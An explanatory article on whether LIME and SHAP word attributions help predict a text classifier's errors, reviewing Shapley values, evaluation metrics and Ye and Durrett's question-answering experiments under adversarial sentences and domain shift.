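# Can LIME and SHAP explanations predict when a text classifier will err?

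## Background: attributions, word counts and error predictors

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a category without a reason for it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions. Each gives every word in a text a number, called its attribution, which measures how strongly the word counted for or against the classifier's prediction.

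LIME and SHAP were both designed with human readers in mind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction. In their leading example, a doctor sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu, and can then accept or reject the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought LIME and five other methods under one theory and derived SHAP from it. Later researchers gave the attributions to a second model, which estimates whether the classifier got the answer right. Tests need to establish whether the attributions help this second model, and whether they help more than inputs that require almost no computation.

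### The task of the second model

Write $f$ for the base classifier, the model whose mistakes are at issue, and $x$ for an input text. The text has a true label $y$, which may differ from the predicted label $f(x)$. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, define the target as

$$t = 1 \text{ if } f(x) = y, \qquad t = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

An error predictor is a model that estimates $t$ without knowing $y$. To build one, a researcher runs $f$ on texts whose true labels are known, marks each prediction right or wrong, turns each text into a list of numbers (its features), and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from the features. The researcher only needs to send texts to $f$ and read its scores, without access to its internals.

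Some papers call the second model a calibrator. The name is slightly confusing, because calibration usually means that answers given with 80% probability are right 80% of the time, whereas an error predictor only has to rank right predictions above wrong ones. The value of $t$ depends on both the text and the classifier. The same review can have $t = 1$ for one base classifier and $t = 0$ for another, so an error predictor trained for one may not work for the other.

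When $f$ has only two possible labels, $f(x)$ and $t$ together determine $y$. Predicting errors is then equivalent to the original classification task, as Ye and Durrett note, so an error predictor may do well simply because it is a better classifier than $f$.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, both begin by damaging the text. They take out some of the words, ask $f$ for its score on what remains, and do this many times over. Let the text have $n$ words, and let $z$ be a string of $n$ zeros and ones in which $z_i = 1$ means that word $i$ stays. Let $h_x(z)$ be the damaged text that $z$ describes. Both methods then fit a linear model, the surrogate,

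$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

by choosing the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is a score, usually the probability of one class, rather than the label. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much each perturbed text counts in the fit, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$.

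Removing a word can mean several things. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) describe how LIME's standard version for text deletes every occurrence of a chosen word at once, so a word that appears ten times gets one score. Ye and Durrett replace the word with a mask token instead. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the classifier's output over the values that the missing features might have taken. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no choice is neutral. Two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong, because they represent missing words differently.

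Given the same damaged texts, what separates LIME from Kernel SHAP is mainly the weight. LIME favours texts close to the original. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, work out the default weight, which depends only on the number $k$ of distinct words kept:

$$\pi_{\text{LIME}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{k/n}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

Kernel SHAP uses

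$$\pi_{\text{SHAP}} = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

For a text of ten different words the two formulas give these weights:

| Words kept | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Only the proportions within a column matter. For a ten-word text, SHAP's kernel gives a one-word fragment the same weight as a nine-word fragment and seventy times the weight of a five-word fragment. The gap is smaller when the weights are added up by length, because there are 252 ways to keep five words and only ten ways to keep one. The one-word fragments together weigh 1.0 and the five-word fragments 0.36. LIME evens out the lengths by first drawing the number of words to delete at random, with every number equally likely. It then weights the fragments, and a one-word fragment counts for about a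 fortieth of a nine-word one. The two methods therefore differ mainly on very short fragments, which get almost no weight in LIME and as much weight as any others in SHAP.

Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP's kernel from a set of requirements, whereas LIME's kernel is a rule of thumb. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose its bandwidth $\nu$, and in one of their examples a word's attribution changes sign as $\nu$ changes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers that rely on misleading cues, still uses the default bandwidth.

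### A Shapley value worked out

SHAP's weights look odd until one sees what they are for. They make the regression return Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are words and the payoff is the classifier's score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the words in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

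This value is the average change in the score when word $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time.

Take the two-word review "not good" and a classifier that returns the probability of a positive review. Suppose it gives 0.5 with no words at all, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.2 for both. There are two orders. If "not" arrives first, it moves the score from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1, and "good" then moves it from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2. If "good" arrives first, it adds 0.4, and "not" then takes away 0.7. Averaging gives

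$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.1 - 0.7) = -0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.2) = +0.1.$$

The two attributions sum to −0.3, which is the change in the model's output from the empty text to the full one (0.2 − 0.5). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Kernel SHAP enforces it by giving infinite weight to the empty and full texts, while LIME does not guarantee it. Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that a missing feature receives an attribution of zero. The second is that a word's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

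The example also shows that a list of one number per word cannot record that "not" reverses "good". In the actual review, "good" lowers the score, since deleting it would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.4, yet its attribution is positive. This happens because the two words interact. Alone, "not" would move the score by −0.1 and "good" by +0.4, which predicts 0.8 for the pair, but the true score is 0.6 lower. The Shapley rule splits that 0.6 equally between the two words. As a result, the surrogate gives 0.6 instead of 0.9 for "good" alone, and 0.1 instead of 0.4 for "not" alone.

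Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of words, which for a twenty-word text takes over a million calls to $f$. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this as intractable beyond a few tokens, so in practice researchers sample subsets or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. LIME by default samples 5,000 versions of each text with words removed. Classifiers built on large language models need even more computation, which *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of financial tables, gives as the main reason SHAP remains little explored for them.

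### The simpler inputs

An error predictor does not need attributions. The alternative that needs the least computation uses only the text. Bag-of-words features count how often each word occurs and ignore word order, so "not good" and "good, not" have the same features. Property counts are coarser. They record how many words of each type occur, such as the number of proper nouns in a question. Ye and Durrett use the name "bag-of-words" for a baseline that uses property counts. Neither kind of count involves the base classifier. An error predictor that uses them can learn that $f$ tends to fail on long questions or on texts about money, but only from the labelled examples of $t$.

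The other alternative, the confidence baseline, uses only the classifier's output. Most classifiers return a probability for each class, and the baseline predicts an error when the highest of these is low. It needs no training and no extra calls to $f$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established it as the standard comparison. They found that the probabilities are poor direct estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. Their film-review classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 74%. But wrong answers still tend to get lower probabilities than right ones, which is enough to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

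The model's highest probability is a simple baseline, but it is hard to beat. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with a range of purpose-built methods on image classifiers, under many kinds of changed input, and found it the best overall. It has a known weakness on text from new sources. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, found that a question-answering model was overconfident on questions from unfamiliar datasets. They trained an error predictor on seven features, none of them attributions: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. At 80% accuracy, the system could then answer 56% of questions, compared with 48% using the highest probability alone. LIME and SHAP should be credited only with gains beyond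 what such simple features achieve.

### Scoring an error predictor

Accuracy is a misleading measure of an error predictor. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a predictor that never predicts an error is also 95% accurate. Researchers therefore measure how well the predictor ranks errors above correct predictions, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the predictor gives a random error a higher score than a random correct prediction. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every error above every correct prediction gives 1.

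AUROC has two limitations. First, it does not account for how rare errors are. On film reviews, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline reached an AUROC of 0.82, but only 12% of the predictions were wrong, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged predictions are errors, was 0.36. Second, it does not show how precisely the threshold must be set. As *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* points out, two groups of scores can be almost perfectly ordered and still lie so close together that a slightly misplaced threshold ruins the result.

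The second common measure is the area under the curve of average answer quality against coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs a system answers when it takes only those the predictor rates it most likely to get right and declines the rest. The area summarises answer quality across all levels of coverage, from 0 to 100%. For question answering, quality is often F1, which measures the overlap in words between the given answer and the correct one.

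Suppose a base classifier answers four inputs and gets three right. If the error predictor ranks the wrong answer as least reliable, average quality at the four levels of coverage is 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.94. If it ranks the wrong answer as most reliable, average quality is 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.48. Both curves end at 0.75 because full coverage includes all four answers, however the error predictor ranks them. The area under the curve therefore depends on both the base classifier and the error predictor, so comparisons mean little unless they use the same $f$ and the same data. Kamath et al. and Jaeger et al. plot the error rate instead of quality, so lower is better in their papers.

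### Wrong, attacked and shifted inputs

Much research that sounds like error prediction tries to detect certain kinds of input rather than predict $t$. Some of it looks for adversarial inputs, which are texts that someone has altered on purpose to make the classifier fail. Some looks for shifted inputs, which come from a different source, topic or task than the training data.

Shifted inputs are often classified correctly. In the experiments of Kamath and colleagues, half the test questions came from familiar data and half from an unfamiliar dataset. A perfect error predictor could have answered 75% of them at 80% accuracy, which implies that about 60% of all the answers were right. Even if the model had made no mistakes on the familiar half, it must have got at least a fifth of the unfamiliar questions right. A system that declined every shifted input would lose those correct answers, so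 Kamath and colleagues call that policy too conservative. However, if a text belongs to none of $f$'s classes, every prediction is wrong by construction, as when a recipe is sent to a classifier that sorts sport from politics.

Classifiers also make many mistakes on ordinary text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace many failures of shift detectors to confusing uncertainty with shift. Low confidence means that the classifier cannot decide between its labels, which happens with ambiguous but familiar inputs, while an unfamiliar input may happen to receive high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's early results, from small classifiers since superseded, showed that success at detecting errors and success at detecting shifted text are only loosely related. On film reviews, the same confidence score reached an AUROC of 0.82 for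 detecting errors and 0.95 for detecting product reviews mixed in among them. On newsgroup posts the order was reversed, with 0.89 for errors and 0.75 for posts on unseen topics. Jaeger and colleagues add that "shifted" has no sharp boundary, whereas a prediction is either right or wrong, and argue that methods meant to detect a classifier's failures should be tested on those failures.

Tests that use adversarial attacks can overstate how well a detector predicts errors. Many attacks fail, meaning the classifier still labels the altered text correctly. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), a benchmark for attack detectors, discarded failed attacks in its main experiments. When they were included, detection of the subtler attacks dropped sharply. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*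 (2022) also keeps only the attacks that fooled the classifier, and draws its clean texts largely from the originals of other successful attacks. Every attacked text in such a test is an error, and there are hardly any ordinary mistakes. A detector can therefore score very well without being tested on the ordinary mistakes that make up most of a deployed classifier's failures.

### What attributions could add in principle

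There is a simple argument that attributions can add nothing. Once $f$ is fixed, LIME and SHAP compute their scores from $x$. Whatever random sampling they use has no connection with $t$. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, holds that computing on data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. In symbols, with $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(\phi(x);\,t) \le I(x;\,t).$$

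So attributions add no information about errors beyond what is in the raw text. An ideal error predictor with unlimited data and computing power would need only the text.

Real error predictors fall far short of that ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same information as the plain version in the classical sense but is useless to a reader without the key. The paper defines usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, as how much seeing the input reduces the best prediction loss any member of the family can achieve. By this measure, computation can create information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the idea to testing datasets, says more cautiously that a derived feature makes existing information easier to use.

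Attributions could do this for an error predictor that has only a few hundred labelled examples. Most words occur once or never in so few examples, so the predictor is unlikely to learn from the text alone how $f$ responds to them. But $f$ was trained on far more data, and attributions describe how its output changes when words are removed from $x$. Word counts contain no information about $f$, since they would be the same for any base classifier. The confidence baseline uses $f$'s output, but only on the complete text.

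Suppose the classifier from the earlier example classifies "not good" correctly but misses the negation in "not, whatever the poster promises, good". In this second review, let the words in between have no effect, and let the score be 0.9 whenever "good" is present and 0.5 otherwise. The Shapley values are then 0 for "not" and +0.4 for "good". Both reviews have the same counts of "not" and "good", so these counts can't distinguish them. Confidence would mislead an error predictor, because the classifier has 80% confidence in its correct answer on the first review and 90% in its wrong answer on the second. The attribution of "not" does differ, from −0.4 in the first review to 0 in the second, and an error predictor could learn from fairly few examples that an error is more likely when "not" has no effect.

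Lundberg and Lee show that if $f$ is a linear model over independent word counts, the SHAP attribution of a word is its coefficient times the difference between its count and the average count. The attribution is therefore the word count, shifted and rescaled. This may still spare a small error predictor some learning, but attributions can offer more than that only if the base classifier responds to word order or context. SHAP attributions also sum to the classifier's score minus a constant, a property called local accuracy, so an error predictor can recover the score from them. An error predictor that does well on SHAP attributions may therefore only have reproduced the confidence baseline with more computation.

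An attribution also has no fixed meaning for $t$. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, partly by using the word "Posting" in the message headers. In the training set, 99% of the examples with that word belonged to the atheism class. A human reader would take a high attribution for "Posting" as a warning, but an error predictor trained on the same collection would treat it as evidence that the prediction is right. On posts from another forum, the attribution would probably be useless as evidence. The labelled examples therefore have to come from the kind of text the predictor will be used on, or from something close to it.

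All this bears on how to measure a gain. Comparing attributions alone with a baseline alone is not enough, because attributions might do worse overall and still catch errors that the baseline misses. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, met the same problem when they asked what the inner layers of language models encode. Their solution is to train one predictor on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline together with the new features, and to subtract:

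$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B;\,\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,0]).$$

The zero stands in for the missing features. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Under the simpler method, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the input layer, they found that the part-of-speech information it did not already supply persisted much deeper. For attributions, $B$ should include at least the classifier's confidence and some description of the text. Ye and Durrett's comparison has this form, with property counts and the model's probabilities on both sides.

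## An error predictor for question answering under attack and domain shift

The fullest direct comparison of attributions with property counts comes from question answering. Ye and Durrett posted it in October 2021 and published it at the ACL conference in May 2022. Their base model receives a question and a passage and returns a stretch of the passage as its answer. Unlike a classifier, it has many possible outputs instead of a fixed list of classes, and its answer can be partly right. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about spam filters or sentiment classifiers.

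An advantage of question answering for testing attributions is that the error predictor can't succeed just by solving the original task, as it can with two classes. Counts and sums don't reveal the answer to a question, so the predictor has to rely on signs of whether the base model's answer is sound.

The base model is RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019 and since superseded. Ye and Durrett trained it on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. On ordinary SQuAD questions, 85.5% of its answers matched the reference exactly, and its average F1 was 92.2 out of 100. They then tested it on three other datasets without further training. SQuAD-Adversarial adds a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. TriviaQA pairs quiz questions with text from the web. HotpotQA also uses Wikipedia, but many of its questions require several steps of reasoning.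 The average F1 fell to 68.0, 62.1 and 66.3 respectively. For each new dataset, they trained the error predictor on 500 labelled examples to identify the bad answers.

### From token scores to 163 features

Ye and Durrett use LIME or SHAP to give each token (a word or piece of a word) an attribution for the model's answer. A standard classifier can't use these scores directly because inputs differ in length and wording, so they group the tokens and add up the attributions in each group.

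The groups come from two labels. One is the segment in which the token stands: the question, the passage or the predicted answer. The other is its part of speech, which an automatic tagger picks from a set of 25, such as proper noun, verb or wh-word ("who", "which"). The three segments, together with the 75 combinations of segment and part of speech, make 78 properties. The feature for a property $v$ is

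$$F_v(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,x_i \text{ has property } v} \phi_i .$$

Replacing $\phi_i$ with 1 in the same formula gives the property count. Every attribution feature therefore has a matching count feature, which makes this comparison cleaner than most. Summing the attributions loses detail, though. If one proper noun in the question has an attribution of +0.3 and another −0.3, the feature is zero, as it would be if neither had mattered.

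The experiment compares three sets of features, each containing the one before:

| Feature set | Contents | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Five highest probabilities, passage length, answer length | 7 |
| With property counts | Basic set plus 78 counts | 85 |
| With attributions | The 85 above plus 78 attribution sums | 163 |

The basic feature set comes from Kamath and colleagues, who also measured how much each feature contributed. Without the five probabilities, the share of questions that their system could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 25%. Without passage length it fell to 52%, while answer length hardly mattered. Passage length helps partly because it differs so much between datasets, and so indicates which one a question came from.

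All three sets include the classifier's probabilities, so attributions can't improve the results merely by reproducing its confidence. Ye and Durrett use each set to train a random forest, which pools the votes of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. They repeat this on 20 random splits into training and test data and average the results.

### Two questions with the same counts

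Two invented examples show what the counts leave out. In the first, the passage reads "Lopez designed the bridge in Porto. Meyer designed the bridge in Turin." The question is "Who designed the bridge in Porto?", and the model correctly answers "Lopez". In the second, the passage reads "Novak painted the chapel in Lyon. Weber painted the chapel in Ghent." The question is "Who painted the chapel in Lyon?", and the model wrongly answers "Weber".

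Both questions contain one wh-word, one verb, one article, one noun, one preposition and one proper noun. The passages match in the same way, and each answer is a single proper noun. Suppose the model's five highest probabilities are also the same, with 0.80 for the chosen answer. Then all 85 features that don't use attributions are equal. Any predictor that uses only these features must give both answers the same score, although one is right and the other wrong.

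Now suppose LIME gives the question words these attributions:

| Word in the question | Bridge question (right) | Chapel question (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| designed / painted | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| bridge / chapel | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Porto / Lyon | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| All other words | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Whole question** | **0.70** | **0.67** |

The question as a whole matters about equally in both cases, but the attribution to its proper nouns is 0.35 for the right answer and 0.02 for the wrong one. For the wrong answer, the model matched "painted" and "chapel", which occur in both sentences of the passage, and made almost no use of the one word that distinguishes the sentences. With enough labelled examples like these, a random forest can learn that a low value of this proper-noun feature goes with errors.

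### Results on the three datasets

The table lists accuracy first and the area under the coverage curve second, both out of 100. Accuracy here is the share of cases where the error predictor correctly judges whether the base model was right.

| Error predictor | SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 62.6 / 70.9 | 67.0 / 76.7 | 63.1 / 75.7 |
| Basic set (7 features) | 63.2 / 76.8 | 70.6 / 76.6 | 64.5 / 76.8 |
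| With property counts (85) | 63.6 / 77.4 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 64.7 / 76.6 |
| With SHAP (163) | 69.3 / 82.9 | 71.8 / 78.2 | 65.3 / 77.8 |
| With LIME (163) | 70.3 / 83.9 | 72.0 / 78.7 | 65.7 / 78.2 |

On SQuAD-Adversarial, property counts and model confidence predict errors poorly. The base model gets 62.1% of answers exactly right, so labeling every answer "right" is 62.1% accurate, and property counts improve on that by only 1.5 points. Ranking the answers at random would give an area of about 68, the model's average F1, and ranking them by the model's confidence gives only 70.9. If the system answers only the quarter of questions rated most likely to be right by the predictor that uses LIME attributions, its average F1 is 92.3, about what the base model achieves on ordinary SQuAD. The figure is 82.9 with property counts and 72.4 with confidence alone.

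The gains on the other two datasets are small but steady. Over the 20 splits, LIME's average advantage over property counts in area was 1.1 points on TriviaQA (standard deviation 0.2) and 1.6 on HotpotQA (0.4), compared with 6.4 on SQuAD-Adversarial (1.4). These deviations reflect the choice of training examples, but not how much the gain would vary with another base model, because all 20 splits use the same one.

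It helps to know how large a gain was possible. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right and the predictor ranks all of them first, quality stays at 1 up to coverage $p$ and then falls as $p/c$, so the area is

$$p + \int_p^1 \frac{p}{c}\,dc = p\,(1 - \ln p).$$

Replacing $p$ with the average F1 gives an upper limit when some answers are partly right. The limits are 94.2 for SQuAD-Adversarial, 91.7 for TriviaQA and 93.5 for HotpotQA. LIME therefore closes about two fifths of the gap between property counts and perfect ranking on SQuAD-Adversarial, and less than a tenth on each of the other two datasets.

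Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 of the most overconfident mistakes their error predictor made on TriviaQA, and 62% were acceptable answers that differed from the reference, or spans that began or ended in a slightly different place. No feature of the input should be expected to predict such "errors".

LIME beat SHAP on all three datasets, by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 points of area. Ye and Durrett suspect the cause is SHAP's kernel, which gives high weight to inputs with only a few words left. When a question and passage are cut to three words, hardly any of the question remains, and the model's score may mean little. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) finds a related problem in tabular and image classifiers, whose probabilities are unreliable on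 the altered inputs that such explanations use. Ye and Durrett's explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving both methods the same kernel.

LIME's lead over property counts did not shrink when the number of labelled examples rose from 100 to 500. It stayed at 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA, and grew from 3.7 to 6.5 points on SQuAD-Adversarial. If attributions helped only when labels were scarce, the lead should have shrunk. It may still do so with thousands of examples, which the experiment did not cover.

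### Why misleading sentences suit attributions

The difference between 6.4 points and 1.1 points has much to do with how the adversarial dataset was built. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) created the misleading sentences in four steps. First, they changed key words in the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some nouns and adjectives with their opposites. Second, they chose a fake answer of the same type as the true one. Third, they used rules to turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Fourth, crowd workers corrected the statement's grammar. The finished sentence was added to the end of the passage.

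In one of their examples, the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the passage gives the answer, Prague. In the added sentence, someone named Tadakatsu moves to Chicago in 1881. This sentence repeats most of the question's wording but changes the name and the year. A model that relies on matching the other words will answer "Chicago", and removing "Tesla" from the question will barely change that answer's score. The attribution to proper nouns in the question therefore measures almost directly whether the attack has worked.

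The random forest used this signal. On SQuAD-Adversarial, its most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, followed by the attribution to verbs in the passage and then the QA model's highest probability. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the highest probability ranked first, which suggests that attributions add less when the model's confidence is still informative.

Property counts for the passage can't show whether the model chose the fake answer, because the added sentence changes them either way. Confidence fails because the added sentence resembles the question so closely that the model can be as confident in the fake answer as it usually is in true ones.

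A predictor could also do well on this dataset by recognising questions from its training examples. Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions from SQuAD and created up to five versions of the misleading sentence for each. Ye and Durrett use 2,560 altered examples, so many of them must share a question. They describe their splits as random and mention no rule for keeping versions of a question together. With 500 of the 2,560 examples in training, probably about a third of the test examples had a near-duplicate in the training set. But these duplicates would have helped the property counts too, since versions of a question have identical question words and nearly identical passages. The counts gained only 0.6 points over the basic set, so duplicates are unlikely to explain most of LIME's lead.

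### Other attribution methods on the same task

A later group repeated the SHAP part of the experiment with more datasets and other ways of scoring tokens. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, mainly studied whether extra training questions written by language models make a question-answering model more robust. For comparison they also trained error predictors for an ordinary RoBERTa model, again with 500 examples. Beside SHAP they tried integrated gradients, which computes attributions from the model's internal derivatives, and scaled attention, which reads them off the weights that the model gives to each token. The areas were:

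| Dataset | Confidence | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 68.5 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

SHAP is indeed about six points better than the alternatives on SQuAD-Adversarial, but the three methods are within about a point of one another on the other five datasets. Those five cover a fair range of ordinary text, including real search queries (Natural Questions), questions about news articles (NewsQA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). Removing words and observing the effect, as SHAP does, seems to have an advantage mainly when someone has planted a sentence to mislead the model.

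The table doesn't show how much any of the methods adds beyond property counts, because Sachdeva and colleagues did not train a predictor on counts alone. For instance, some unknown part of the 4.7-point rise from confidence to SHAP on BioASQ would have come from these simpler features.

### Transfer to other datasets

In practice, there may be no labelled examples of the text a system will process next. Ye and Durrett therefore trained error predictors on one dataset and tested them on another. In this setting, the predictors need to outperform the confidence baseline, which requires no training.

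| Trained on → tested on | Confidence | Basic set | With property counts | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA → TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA → SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA → SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| SQuAD-Adversarial → TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD-Adversarial → HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

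When transferred between the two natural datasets, the LIME predictor still beats property counts by 1.0 and 2.0 points, but it beats the seven basic features by only 0.9 and 0.3. In every transfer to or from SQuAD-Adversarial, all the trained predictors do worse than plain confidence. LIME's worst drop is from SQuAD-Adversarial to HotpotQA, where it scores 4.3 points below confidence and 3.7 below the basic features. The rule that made attributions useful against misleading sentences hurts performance on questions without them.

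Attributions would be hard to use as a defence because the large gain came from a predictor trained on 500 labelled examples of the same attack. A defender who has those examples already knows what the attack looks like, and would probably need new examples for a new attack.

### Mixed questions and the option to decline

A second test gave a better result. It follows the selective setting of Kamath and colleagues, in which a system receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions and may decline to answer some of them. The error predictor trains on 1,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and 1,000 from one other dataset. Half of the test questions are ordinary SQuAD questions, and half come from a dataset that may be new to the predictor.

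The LIME predictor performed best in all nine combinations of datasets. Its lead over property counts was largest when the test mixture contained SQuAD-Adversarial and the training mixture did not. After training with TriviaQA, it reached an area of 90.9, against 85.3 for property counts and 85.0 for confidence. After training with HotpotQA, the figures were 91.7, 85.1 and 85.0. When neither mixture contained adversarial questions, the lead ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points.

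This is compatible with the transfer results, where a predictor trained on TriviaQA was worse than confidence on SQuAD-Adversarial, because both the training and test data have changed. The training data now include ordinary SQuAD questions, which share their source and style with the adversarial ones, so the predictor can learn what attributions look like when the model handles such questions well. Half of the test questions are now ordinary SQuAD questions too, and the model mostly answers these correctly, so a predictor can gain a lot just by ranking them above the altered ones.

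The size of that effect can be estimated. Suppose a predictor separates the two halves perfectly but ranks at random within each. Average F1 is then 92.2 up to a coverage of one half, after which the altered questions, with their average of 68.0, pull it down. The area comes to

$$0.5 \times 92.2 + \int_{0.5}^{1}\left(68.0 + \frac{12.1}{c}\right)dc \approx 88.5 .$$

A predictor that only detected the altered passages, with no knowledge of which answers are wrong, would beat property counts by about three points. Ye and Durrett's own explanation for the result is that the basic features make it hard to distinguish SQuAD from SQuAD-Adversarial. The overall figures don't show how much LIME helped find errors within each half and how much it only helped distinguish the halves. Separate areas for the two halves would have shown this.

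Kamath and colleagues also found their own predictor most useful in the selective setting. Its advantage over confidence nearly vanished as they shifted the mix of test data toward a single source. This fits the results on TriviaQA alone, where the basic features and confidence have almost the same area, 76.6 and 76.7.

### Fine-tuning and the cost in queries

Anyone with 500 labelled examples and access to the model's weights could instead use the examples to fine-tune the model. Ye and Durrett tried this and ranked the fine-tuned model's answers by its own confidence. On SQuAD-Adversarial the area was 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the LIME predictor. (Their table for this comparison prints SHAP's result, 82.9, in LIME's row.) Fine-tuning also did better on HotpotQA, by 82.5 to 78.2, but the LIME predictor was slightly ahead on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6.

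Fine-tuning can increase the areas both by changing which answers are withheld and by correcting some of them, whereas an error predictor can only do the first. On SQuAD-Adversarial, fine-tuning raised the average F1 from 68.0 to 84.3, probably in part because the attack is so regular. According to *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), a model trained on adversarial sentences of this kind can learn to ignore them. The paper's remedy is to vary the sentences' position and the fake answers. Ye and Durrett did not add an error predictor to the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether attributions would still have helped there.

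Kamath and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion without using attributions. When they had examples from the dataset they would test on, training the question-answering model on those examples worked better than using them to train an error predictor. The case for an error predictor is strongest when the model is available only as a service.

Unfortunately, that is also where attributions are most expensive. For each question-answering input, Ye and Durrett run the model on 2,048 masked versions. The 500 training examples alone require about a million calls, and every new question needs another 2,048 before the system can decide whether to show its answer. The seven basic features and the property counts require no calls beyond the one that produced the answer. Ye and Durrett acknowledge the expense and suggest that the method suits customers who pay for access to a model rather than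 for each query. Even with direct access, Sachdeva and colleagues needed three to four days per experiment for SHAP and one to two hours for each of the other attribution methods.

### Comparisons still missing

Property counts are a weak substitute for the text because they record that a question has two proper nouns but not which ones. Ye and Durrett did not compare them with counts of the actual words. This omission matters a lot on SQuAD-Adversarial, where the same few fake answers recur because Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer by hand for each. A predictor given the base model's answer might learn within 500 examples that "Central Park", one of these fake answers, is nearly always wrong.

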